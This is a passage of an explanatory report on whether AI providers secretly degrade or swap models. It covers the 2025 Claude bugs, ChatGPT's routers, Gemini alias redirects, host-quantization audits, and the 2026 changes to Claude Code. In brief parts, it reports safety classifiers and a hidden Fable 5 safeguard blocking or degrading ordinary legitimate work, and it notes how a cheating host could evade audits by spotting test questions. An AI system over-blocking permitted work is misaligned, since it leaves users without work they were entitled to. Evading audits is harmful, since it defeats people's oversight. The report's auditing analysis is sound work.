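A small effect remains possible. The variance comparison is too rough to rule out swings in the model's true average with a standard deviation of about three points out of 100. The researchers have published their data and code, so anyone can run a more direct test by choosing the busy hours in advance from usage figures and comparing the scores in those hours with the rest. A sample of 6,930 answers, split evenly between busy and quiet hours, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two points. Even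 a clear result would apply only to one model and one question about light bulbs.

### Five days of particle physics

A smaller check found that speed changed over the week but quality apparently did not. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents search simulated particle collisions for signs of a new particle. They ran the same task with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend, to see whether the date affected the results.

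OpenAI's API responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it. The average results were fairly stable across the five days. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, for instance because an agent did not submit a valid results file. The researchers considered this normal, given how often runs failed in their other experiments.

Each configuration had only 16 runs, and the results varied a lot from run to run, so the check could have missed a substantial drop in quality. It is still a useful example of how the belief can form, because a user who finds the service quicker on Saturday may well think it is also better then. Xin and colleagues' overload test was far more precise, but it did not use a live service.

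### The Claude bugs of 2025

In late August 2025, complaints about Claude's answers multiplied, and many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power at their expense. Quality had in fact fallen. On 17 September, the company published a postmortem, an engineering report on what had gone wrong. Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial condensed copy, describes three bugs that overlapped:

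| Bug | What went wrong | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers meant for a coming version that could take in much longer texts | Sonnet 4, from 5 August until a fix on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on some of the chips gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September |
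| Dropped tokens | A software fault sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration | Haiku 3.5, late August to early September; probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests among its servers. The change accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to postmortem passages quoted by InfoQ (2025).

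The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose that 100 people each send 20 messages, and 16% of all messages go to a wrong server and get a bad answer. If each message were routed independently, 97 of the 100 people would get at least one bad answer, and the average person would get about three. If the routing were perfectly sticky, 16 people would get 20 bad answers each and be certain that the model had collapsed, while the other 84 would get none and be puzzled by the complaints.

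A routing bug sent at least one message from about 30% of Claude Code users to the wrong kind of server. It hardly affected customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affecting less than 0.0004% on Google's. Two programmers could therefore have given very different but accurate accounts of Sonnet 4.

The corrupted output was easier to recognise because Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. Ordinary sampling almost never produces such output, so a single instance gave a user good evidence of a fault, much better than a vague or careless answer would.

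The bug that dropped tokens was the hardest to find. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to discard unlikely tokens before each random draw, and it was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. But some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared. Engineers had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. They removed it on 26 August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper bug in the approximate method.

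This last bug comes closest to matching the belief that quality falls at busy times. The approximate method gave completely wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Since traffic affects batch size, other people's requests could have affected whether an answer was wrong. However, the postmortem links the fault to particular batch sizes, not to large ones, so answers were not necessarily worse at busy times.

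The timing of the misrouting also counts against the idea that Anthropic was lowering quality to cope with heavy demand. The misrouting was worst during an hour on a Sunday, whereas the peak hours Anthropic named in 2026 were all on weekdays. The load-balancing change affected how the company distributed traffic and did not depend on traffic being too high.

### Why the bugs took weeks to find

The misrouting lasted a month before Anthropic fixed it. The company's regular tests had not detected the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a coding agent writes one wrong line and then corrects it, the test may record a success, even though a user would have had to wait and might have watched the agent struggle.

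Privacy rules slowed the search as well. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the answers that had gone wrong. The dropped-token bug was also erratic. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could appear or disappear when an engineer switched on a debugging tool.

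The complaints were confusing because three bugs were producing different symptoms at different rates on different models, which together looked like random, inconsistent decline. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic had no good way to match complaints with recent changes to its systems and did not immediately link the rise to that change.

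Anthropic's public account also came in stages. On 9 September, the programmer Willison (2025) quoted a notice in *Anthropic status* describing two resolved bugs that affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Anthropic had previously reported a fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that one of the bugs had also affected Opus 3, so anyone who relied on the first notices would have underestimated the problem.

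In I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), an angry blogger complained that Opus 4.1 had lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words, and pointed out that the trouble overlapped with new usage limits on 28 August. The blogger suggested that Anthropic had either rushed out the limits and then had to patch the resulting faults, or deliberately lowered quality to manage load and lied about it. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, another user described a feed full of people who were sure that Anthropic was quantizing the model.

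These users were right that answers had got worse, and they noticed before Anthropic's own tests detected it. If the postmortem is accurate, their explanation was wrong. In it, Anthropic attributes the decline to the bugs alone and says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check this, but the account is detailed, unflattering and consistent with the symptoms. A plan to save money would not explain the Thai characters that appeared in English answers.

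New limits and worse answers arrived in the same week, and a shortage of chips would have explained both. The blogger's inference from that timing was reasonable but wrong. The load-balancing change came a day after the limits, but users had no way of knowing about it. The blogger also demanded that Anthropic publish its routing percentages and the dates of its changes, and many of these appeared in the postmortem eight days later.

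Individual complaints from that period are harder to judge. The corrupted output affected Opus 4.1 only from 25 to 28 August, and the blog post does not date the failure with the long document. One of the bugs may have caused it, or it may have been an ordinary bad answer at a time when users were looking for bad answers.

### The winter break theory

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become "lazy" and was refusing to complete tasks. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change was not intentional. Some people proposed a seasonal explanation: the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December, and was imitating them because its hidden instructions included the date.

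This "winter break" theory attributes lower quality to the date rather than to load. It is less absurd than it sounds, because people do write differently about December.

A developer, Rob Lynch, tested the theory by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task while telling it that the month was either May or December. Lynch collected 477 answers for each month. In the results quoted by Willison, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% lower. (The unit was probably characters, since GPT-4 Turbo could write at most 4,096 tokens in one answer.) A t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, gave a p-value below 0.00000023, so chance alone would almost never produce such a gap.

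Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers do not follow the normal distribution that a t-test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo found no significant difference with a test suited to such data. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a replication attempt that used a t-test and got a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. It suggests that the number of answers, and whether one counts characters or tokens, may explain the different results.

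Sample size is the more convincing explanation. Averages of 477 answers follow a bell curve closely even if single answers do not, so Arawjo's objection does not by itself overturn Lynch's result. Lynch's figures imply that single answers had a standard deviation of roughly 630. With that much spread, a replication would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size Lynch found. BestHub estimates that the original test cost about $28 per run, which discouraged people from collecting large samples. If the months were the same, chance would produce a gap as large as the one behind the p-value of 0.089 only about one time in eleven, so that result is not evidence that they are the same.

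Even if Lynch's result is correct, it falls well short of proving the theory. Almost any change to a prompt can alter the answers, as reordering the questions probably did in Vasilyev's study. Lynch compared only two months, so the difference may have had nothing to do with holidays. A shorter program may also be as good as a longer one, and a 5% difference in length would hardly explain why ChatGPT was refusing to finish people's work.

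Researchers could run a better test at any time of year, because the theory depends on the date in the model's instructions rather than the actual date. In a single afternoon, they could collect several hundred answers for each month by changing the date in the instructions, then have someone who cannot see the dates judge whether the December answers are worse.

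## The belief that a weaker model is secretly swapped in

A programmer who relied on GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, found the results unusable after installing an update. The programmer then noticed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini in the tool's usage records. In *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, the programmer called these records proof that Codex was "silently downgrading users."

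A programmer who chose GPT-5.5 and finds GPT-5.4 Mini in the usage records has better evidence of a swap than most complaints offer, but the records have other possible explanations. A coding tool can give a small model secondary tasks, such as summarising a long conversation, while the chosen model writes the code. To prove a swap, the programmer would need a record of GPT-5.4 Mini answering a request meant for GPT-5.5.

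### The argument from cost

People who believe in secret swaps usually argue as follows:

1. A weaker model is cheaper to run.
2. Customers can't easily see which model is answering them.
3. The answers have got worse.
4. Therefore, the company has swapped in a weaker model.

The first premise, that a weaker model is cheaper to run, is generally true. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits, so a company that quantizes it to fewer bits can run it on fewer chips. A smaller model can save even more. The motive is especially clear with subscriptions, because the customer pays the same monthly fee whatever each answer costs the company. But a weaker model isn't always cheaper for a whole task, since it may need several attempts where a stronger model needs only one.

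The second premise holds for a single customer who has seen only a few answers, because a smaller model can beat a larger one on single runs, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found. It holds less well for customers as a group, because some tools record which model answered, and outsiders can compare hundreds of answers statistically. The employees who set up the swap would also have to keep it secret.

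The third premise, that quality has dropped, is often unproven, because an unchanged model also has bad days. Even when it is true, it doesn't follow that a weaker model was swapped in, since bugs, new versions and changed settings can all make answers worse. The motive does little to settle which of these happened, because a swap would save the company money every day, including the days when the answers are good.

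Suppose a user starts by giving a secret swap a 2% chance, some other equally harmful change an 8% chance, and no change at all a 90% chance. The user then fails at five or more of ten tasks in a day. As calculated earlier, the chance of such a day is 3.3% if the model succeeds 80% of the time and 15% if its success rate has fallen to 70%. The chance of a swap is now

$$\frac{0.02\times 0.15}{0.02\times 0.15+0.08\times 0.15+0.90\times 0.033}\approx 7\%$$

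The chance of another harmful change has risen to 27%, so it is still four times as likely as a swap. The starting figures are invented, but a bad day would leave the ratio unchanged whatever they were, because it is equally likely under both explanations. Only evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as a model's name in a log, can change the ratio.

AI companies can save money openly, with usage limits, higher prices at peak hours or a cheaper default model. A company that sold a named model but served another would risk lawsuits and losing its customers' trust. These are reasons to doubt a secret swap, but they don't rule it out. Since 2025, several companies have changed which model answers a request, sometimes without telling the user.

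### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router that chose between a quick chat model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the router had been broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

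Users had good reason to find GPT-5 disappointing that day, but the cause was a technical failure, which OpenAI publicly admitted the next day.

When the router worked, it gave people more answers from reasoning models, which are more expensive to run, whereas a cost-cutting router would have given them fewer. According to The Decoder, Altman said that use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Some users could still have been worse off, especially those who had always picked a reasoning model by hand.

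On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI said its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

On 27 September, users discovered that ChatGPT had begun switching models. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* describes ChatGPT data showing that an undocumented model, gpt-5-chat-safety, was answering some messages. Willison quotes a statement from the next day in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for single messages on "sensitive and emotional topics". Turley also said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

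The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched them to a stricter model. The triggers were also broader than the "acute distress" described in the first announcement. In Lex's tests, ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional messages and questions about its own persona to the stricter model.

People who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many users were attached to, were therefore right that a different model was answering some of their messages without notice. OpenAI had announced the plan, but not its start date or the full range of topics. There is little sign that the aim was to save money. Turley said that the replacement was either a reasoning model, which does more computing for each answer, or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. On 3 October, OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to its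 *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Whether the replacement was "weaker" depends on the user, since a stricter model may be safer for someone in a crisis but worse for someone who wanted GPT-4o's tone.

OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan in an update dated 11 December, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). In the release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, OpenAI described the change as a way to "maximise choice". Users would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the Thinking model. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, according to The Decoder. OpenAI kept automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers.

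The rollback also stopped ChatGPT from passing these users' messages to another model when the messages showed signs of distress. OpenAI justified this by saying GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety tests.

Of all these changes, the rollback looks most like cost-cutting, though OpenAI did not give cost as a reason. It affected people who pay little or nothing. Before the router, under 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, so few were likely to start selecting Thinking by hand. For hard questions, many users now got a weaker service under the same name, ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the change in its release notes, but few people read those, and a free user who missed the announcement could easily have suspected a secret swap.

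### Safeguards that change the model

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that such a model can help defenders find software weaknesses but also brings new risks. OpenAI therefore used automated classifiers to look for suspicious activity.

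*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that OpenAI sends a flagged request to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at cybersecurity. After repeated flags, OpenAI can send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user resolves the problem through its Trusted Access programme or the restriction ends. One programmer may therefore get GPT-5.2 all day while a colleague on the same plan never does.

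On 12 February, a Codex subscriber noticed that the tool had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on the logs, found that a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 had answered, and posted the entry on Hacker News in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The entry is strong evidence of a swap because it shows which model completed the response. It doesn't show why the swap happened, but the cybersecurity safeguard is the most likely reason.

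Vaughan reports that by 30 April, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request, and the response logs included the model's name. By then, programmers had reported dozens of cases in which the classifier flagged ordinary work. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 users whose requests need extra checks may now see a message that lets them choose to retry with a faster but possibly less capable model.

Anthropic uses a similar fallback. The company says it runs automated checks on every request to Claude Fable 5 and passes many questions about offensive cybersecurity and biology to an Opus model. Users can see when this happens. The biology safeguard catches so much legitimate work that Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research.

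The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, which summarises reporting by The Register, describes another safeguard that Anthropic initially hid, a set of interventions meant to hinder the development of rival frontier models. On 11 June 2026, after complaints, Anthropic announced that affected requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company said in a statement quoted by WinBuzzer (2026) that it had "made the wrong trade-off."

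The hidden safeguard is the closest of these cases to a silent downgrade. Anthropic deliberately limited what some people could get from Fable 5 without telling them when it did so. It did this to block a kind of work, and nothing suggests that it was trying to save computing power. A researcher could reasonably have suspected interference in a poor answer about training a language model, but not in a poor cake recipe.

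Even with the fallback visible, one user in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (2026) complains of having to stop the replacement model, switch back to Fable and try again. Developers who use the API have more control. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safeguard blocks a request, they get a labelled refusal and can arrange for another model to answer. If they choose automatic fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic says the response records the switch. Developers who resend the request themselves can claim a credit towards the cost, which would make little sense if the aim were to profit from the switch.

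### A dated name that moved

On 6 May 2025, Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and made the name of the 25 March version point to it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* announced the redirect and said developers could use the "improved model" at the same price without doing anything. In effect, Google turned a snapshot, which is meant never to change, into an alias. Both versions were previews, which companies tend to change more freely than finished products.

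Google announced the redirect in a sentence at the end of its post, where it was easy to miss. Willison found it after he had hurried to add the new version's name to a programming tool. Each response included a field with the name of the version that produced it, so developers could check for themselves. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), one developer reported that this field still showed a March version late on 7 May, and asked when the redirect would return.

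Google later redirected the May version too. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that the May version's answers had become less detailed and less accurate, and now resembled those of the main Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that the May name now pointed to that model, so the customer had correctly detected the change from the answers alone.

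The customer also thought the new version was worse, but that is one person's opinion. A company can sincerely regard an update as an improvement even when it makes some customers' work worse. Google announced the March redirect, kept the price the same and described the new model as better, so this wasn't a silent downgrade. But a programmer who had tested a product with the March version and missed the announcement would have been using a model they hadn't tested.

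### Companies that host other developers' models

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets any company with suitable hardware run the models and sell access. Dozens of hosts may offer a model under the same name at different prices. These hosts have a stronger motive than the developer to save money by lowering quality, because customers can easily compare prices but not quality, and may blame the model for poor answers.

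A host can cut costs by serving a different model or by quantizing the one it advertises. Quantization is often legitimate, and many hosts state the precision they use. Customers have reason to complain when a host advertises full precision and delivers less, or when it doesn't disclose the precision and the loss of quality matters.

The strongest evidence of fraud comes from unofficial resellers, known as shadow APIs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study in which about 45.8% of these services failed a check of the model's identity. One that claimed to offer GPT-5 gave answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A failed check can have innocent causes, so 45.8% isn't the share of resellers who cheat. But someone who buys cheap GPT-5 access from an unknown reseller has much better grounds for suspicion than someone who pays OpenAI.

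Hosts also appear to change their models without saying so. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 API endpoints, each one model from one provider, for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, 34 of them to models with published weights. When the researchers asked about some earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

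The researchers used the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services return along with the answer. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. They then compared the average probabilities in one set of 24 samples with those in the next. Averaging reduces the rounding noise that batching causes, making even a small change to the weights detectable. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, it would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

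This method detects changes but cannot identify their cause, because a new chip, a software update, quantization or a different model can each shift the probabilities. The method is also poorly suited to testing whether hosts use a lighter model at busy hours. If a host did so every afternoon, both 24-hour periods would contain the same number of afternoon samples, and their averages would match.

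Chauvin and colleagues tracked 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and found no changes. At the average rate for all providers, they would have found about six. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept those API models stable, but the study didn't cover the ChatGPT app. The test prompt, the letter "x", also wouldn't trigger a router that responds to emotional messages.

### How outsiders identify a model

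A tester can check whether a host is running the model it advertises by comparing the host's answers with those of a genuine copy. In the simplest version, the tester asks both the same ten questions, ten times each, and measures how much the answers differ. If answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do, the host is probably running a different model or using different settings.

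*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only one answer from the host per question. The tester asks the host 100 questions once each and asks a genuine copy of the model each question 100 times. The tester scores every answer by how unusual its tokens are for the genuine model, then ranks the host's score for each question among the 100 genuine scores.

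If the host is running the same model, each of its answers is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 questions the ranks should spread out evenly. If it is running a different model, too many of its answers will usually land near one end. The researchers set the test to give a false alarm 5% of the time.

They tried it on quantized copies of three small models. The detection rates below are averages over every possible share of swapped requests, from none to all:

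| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 5% |

The test flagged the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma no more often than it raised false alarms, so it could not tell them from the originals. If 100 answers from an 8-bit copy look like the original's, the loss of quality is probably small. But the researchers stopped each answer after 30 tokens, and small errors could add up in a long piece of reasoning.

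Zhu and colleagues also tested live hosts. Their method flagged Llama in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, but it flagged Gemma at Nebius in only 31%. A formatting difference can also trigger a flag. The simpler comparison of texts flagged Mistral at Hugging Face in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

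Zhang and colleagues' method, IRIS, prompts a service for random digits or coin flips. Language models are poor at producing random sequences, and each has its own biases, which a classifier can learn to recognise. IRIS can also estimate what share of requests a substitute model is answering.

The size of that share largely determines how many requests a tester needs. Suppose that a substitute answers a share $\epsilon$ of requests, and that each of its answers has a probability $q$ of containing a sign that the genuine model never produces. The chance of seeing at least one such sign in $m$ requests is

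$$1-(1-\epsilon q)^m$$

If a weaker model answers 10% of requests and half of its answers contain a sign that the advertised model never produces, 59 requests give a tester a 95% chance of detecting it. But similar models produce similar answers, so the tester has to look for a small rise in how often a sign appears. Halving the weaker model's share of requests then roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

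In tests on 17 models, IRIS detected a substitute in 85% of trials on average when the substitute answered 30% of the 80 requests. It gave false alarms in 1.7% of trials. These figures cover 218 of the 272 possible pairings. The researchers treated the other 54 as too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related. A company that wanted a discreet swap would probably choose a closely related model, so the detection rate for such swaps could be much lower.

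IRIS could also distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same open model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to quantization and software. This is evidence that hosts vary, but it does not show which hosts, if any, gave worse answers. IRIS also does not try to detect lower reasoning effort.

### Honest settings that look like cheating

Hosts often choose different temperatures, add their own hidden instructions or discourage a model from repeating itself. Each choice changes the text, so a test that relies on one exact pattern of answers can wrongly indicate that an honest host has swapped the model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *API-TAIL* to allow for these differences.

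The tester collects 200 answers and uses a genuine copy of the model to calculate how unlikely each one is. The software then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, assuming that a legitimate temperature setting affects all the answers in a similar way. If a substitute model handles only some requests, a few answers should still be very unlikely after this adjustment. The test reports a possible substitution if there are more of these than legitimate settings normally produce.

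The researchers mixed real answers from other models into answers from the model being tested. For Qwen3.8-27B, with the long answers and default settings of an ordinary user, API-TAIL detected the following shares of swaps:

| Substitute | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
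| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same substitute model served by an outside host and by its developer. API-TAIL usually detected the outside host's version when it answered 10% of requests, but never detected the developer's. The way a company serves a model can therefore affect the test as much as which model it is. Someone using API-TAIL to look for a quiet return to the previous release could easily miss it.

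On 26 live endpoints that the researchers had classed as honest, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% and was usually below 1%. The classification relied on the hosts' own descriptions and a short check of the temperature setting, so the low rates are also some evidence that the hosts were honest. API-TAIL would almost certainly have flagged a host that sent a tenth of its requests to a very different model. It could still have missed a host that used a closely related model, or one that recognised test questions and sent only those to the genuine model.

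The test's low false-alarm rate depended on knowing which settings an honest host might use. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their list of settings, the test flagged the developer's own Qwen service in 27% of short-answer audits. Even with the full list, it flagged a host that disclosed adding its own hidden instructions, in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. Hosts that used 4-bit weights almost always passed the test with short answers.

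A failed test can therefore be misleading, especially if cheating is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 hosts secretly send 10% of their requests to the previous release, and a test catches 69% of such swaps and gives false alarms for 5% of honest hosts. It will flag three or four of the cheats and about five honest hosts, so a host that fails is more likely to be honest. Repeating the test will clear hosts that failed by bad luck, but an honest host with unusual settings will keep failing, so the tester has to ask about its settings or reproduce them.

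These methods are least useful for checking the companies people suspect most often. The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need a copy of the weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish for their main models. IRIS needs only a service that the tester trusts, so it can check a reseller against OpenAI's own API, but there is no independent copy to check OpenAI against. Outsiders can still compare a service with its own earlier behavior, but only 23% of the working endpoints Chauvin and colleagues tried on OpenRouter returned token probabilities. ChatGPT's users would also have to tell changes in the model from changes in the app around it.

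## Changes to the product around an unchanged model

A company can leave a model's weights alone and still give its customers worse answers by changing the harness. The weights determine which tokens are likely to follow a given text, but the harness assembles most of that text and sets the reasoning effort.

Changing only the reasoning effort can change how well a model performs. In the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted the model's performance as a curve across effort levels instead of giving a single score. An app user gets one point on that curve, which the provider chooses unless the user changes the setting.

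In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. A senior director at AMD wrote in a widely shared post that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), many people suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to control costs or to free computing power for newer models such as Mythos.

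Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product, one each to how long Claude thought, how much of its earlier reasoning it could see, and its hidden instructions. The company says the API was unaffected.

### Less thinking by default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort level to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and the extra thinking used up their allowance. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code sends an effort level with each request, so Anthropic only had to change that value.

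In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Both could be accurate, because a small average loss can include a large loss on hard problems. Suppose medium effort makes no difference to 90% of tasks but lowers the success rate on the hardest 10% from 60% to 40%. The average success rate falls by only two percentage points, but for a programmer who uses the tool only for hard problems, it now fails six times in ten instead of four.

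Anthropic announced the new default, medium effort, in a dialog box inside Claude Code, and users could change it with a short command. After the complaints, Anthropic added notices at startup and made the effort selector more visible. Most users still stayed on medium, so Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

### Lost reasoning in old sessions

Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that it can see why it made a particular edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make old sessions faster and cheaper to resume. A bug turned this into a continuing loss of memory:

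1. A programmer leaves a session idle for over an hour. By then, the server has discarded its stored calculations for the conversation, so it will have to process the text again.
2. When the programmer returns, Claude Code instructs the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning, which leaves less text to process. Anthropic meant this to happen once.
3. Because of the bug, Claude Code repeats the instruction on every later turn. Claude can still see what it did, but loses more and more of its reasons.
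4. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, that counts as a new turn, and Claude loses even the reasoning behind its current step.

Suppose Claude had decided not to edit a file because another program depended on it. A few turns later, Claude could see that the file was unedited but not why, and might then edit it. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive, and noticed its odd choices of tools.

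Anthropic believes the same bug made some people's usage limits run out faster than expected. A server can reuse its stored calculations only for unchanged text. Each deletion changed the conversation, so the server had to redo calculations it could otherwise have reused.

The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, but some people do much of their work in such sessions. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions left open for later and estimated spending more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A programmer who began a new session for every task would not have encountered the bug.

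Starting a new session therefore did help, until the new session had also been idle for an hour. Programmers could have confirmed this by comparing several new sessions with several old ones on the same task. Anthropic fixed the bug in a new version of Claude Code on 10 April, though sessions that were already open may have kept running the old code.

### A limit on words

Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, wrote more than Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, this made it smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, the company also added a line to Claude Code's hidden instructions. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail.

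Anthropic found that limiting Claude's notes between steps to 25 words, combined with other changes to the instructions, made Claude worse at coding. Anthropic does not explain how, but a likely reason is that a model builds on its own text, and such short notes may leave out something Claude needs later.

Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, its engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the hidden instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

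Few individual users could have detected such a small drop. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77% for the user in the earlier example, who does ten tasks a day, the chance of failing at five or more tasks in a day would rise from 3.3% to 5.7%. More than half of these terrible days would have happened without the drop. The effect on everyday work may also have been smaller than 3%, since that figure comes from only one of the tests.

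### Why three changes looked like one decline

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when and how they used the tool. Anthropic's dates show what a user of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 could have encountered:

| Dates | Default effort | Sessions resumed after an hour | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium | Normal | No |
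| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Lost earlier reasoning | No |
| 7–9 April | High | Lost earlier reasoning | No |
| 10–15 April | High | Normal in the new version | No |
| 16–19 April | High | Normal in the new version | Yes |

The lower default effort and the memory bug overlapped for about twelve days. During that time, a programmer who kept the default effort but always started new sessions got less thinking but no memory loss. A colleague who had chosen high effort but left sessions open overnight got only the memory loss. Someone who chose high effort and always started new sessions would have seen nothing wrong and might have thought the complaints were imaginary.

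The overlap also made it hard for users to work out the cause. Someone who raised the effort to high and found that Claude still forgot things would naturally conclude that effort wasn't the problem. The changes also affected two related products, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, so anyone who noticed the same decline in more than one product had a reason to blame the model the products shared.

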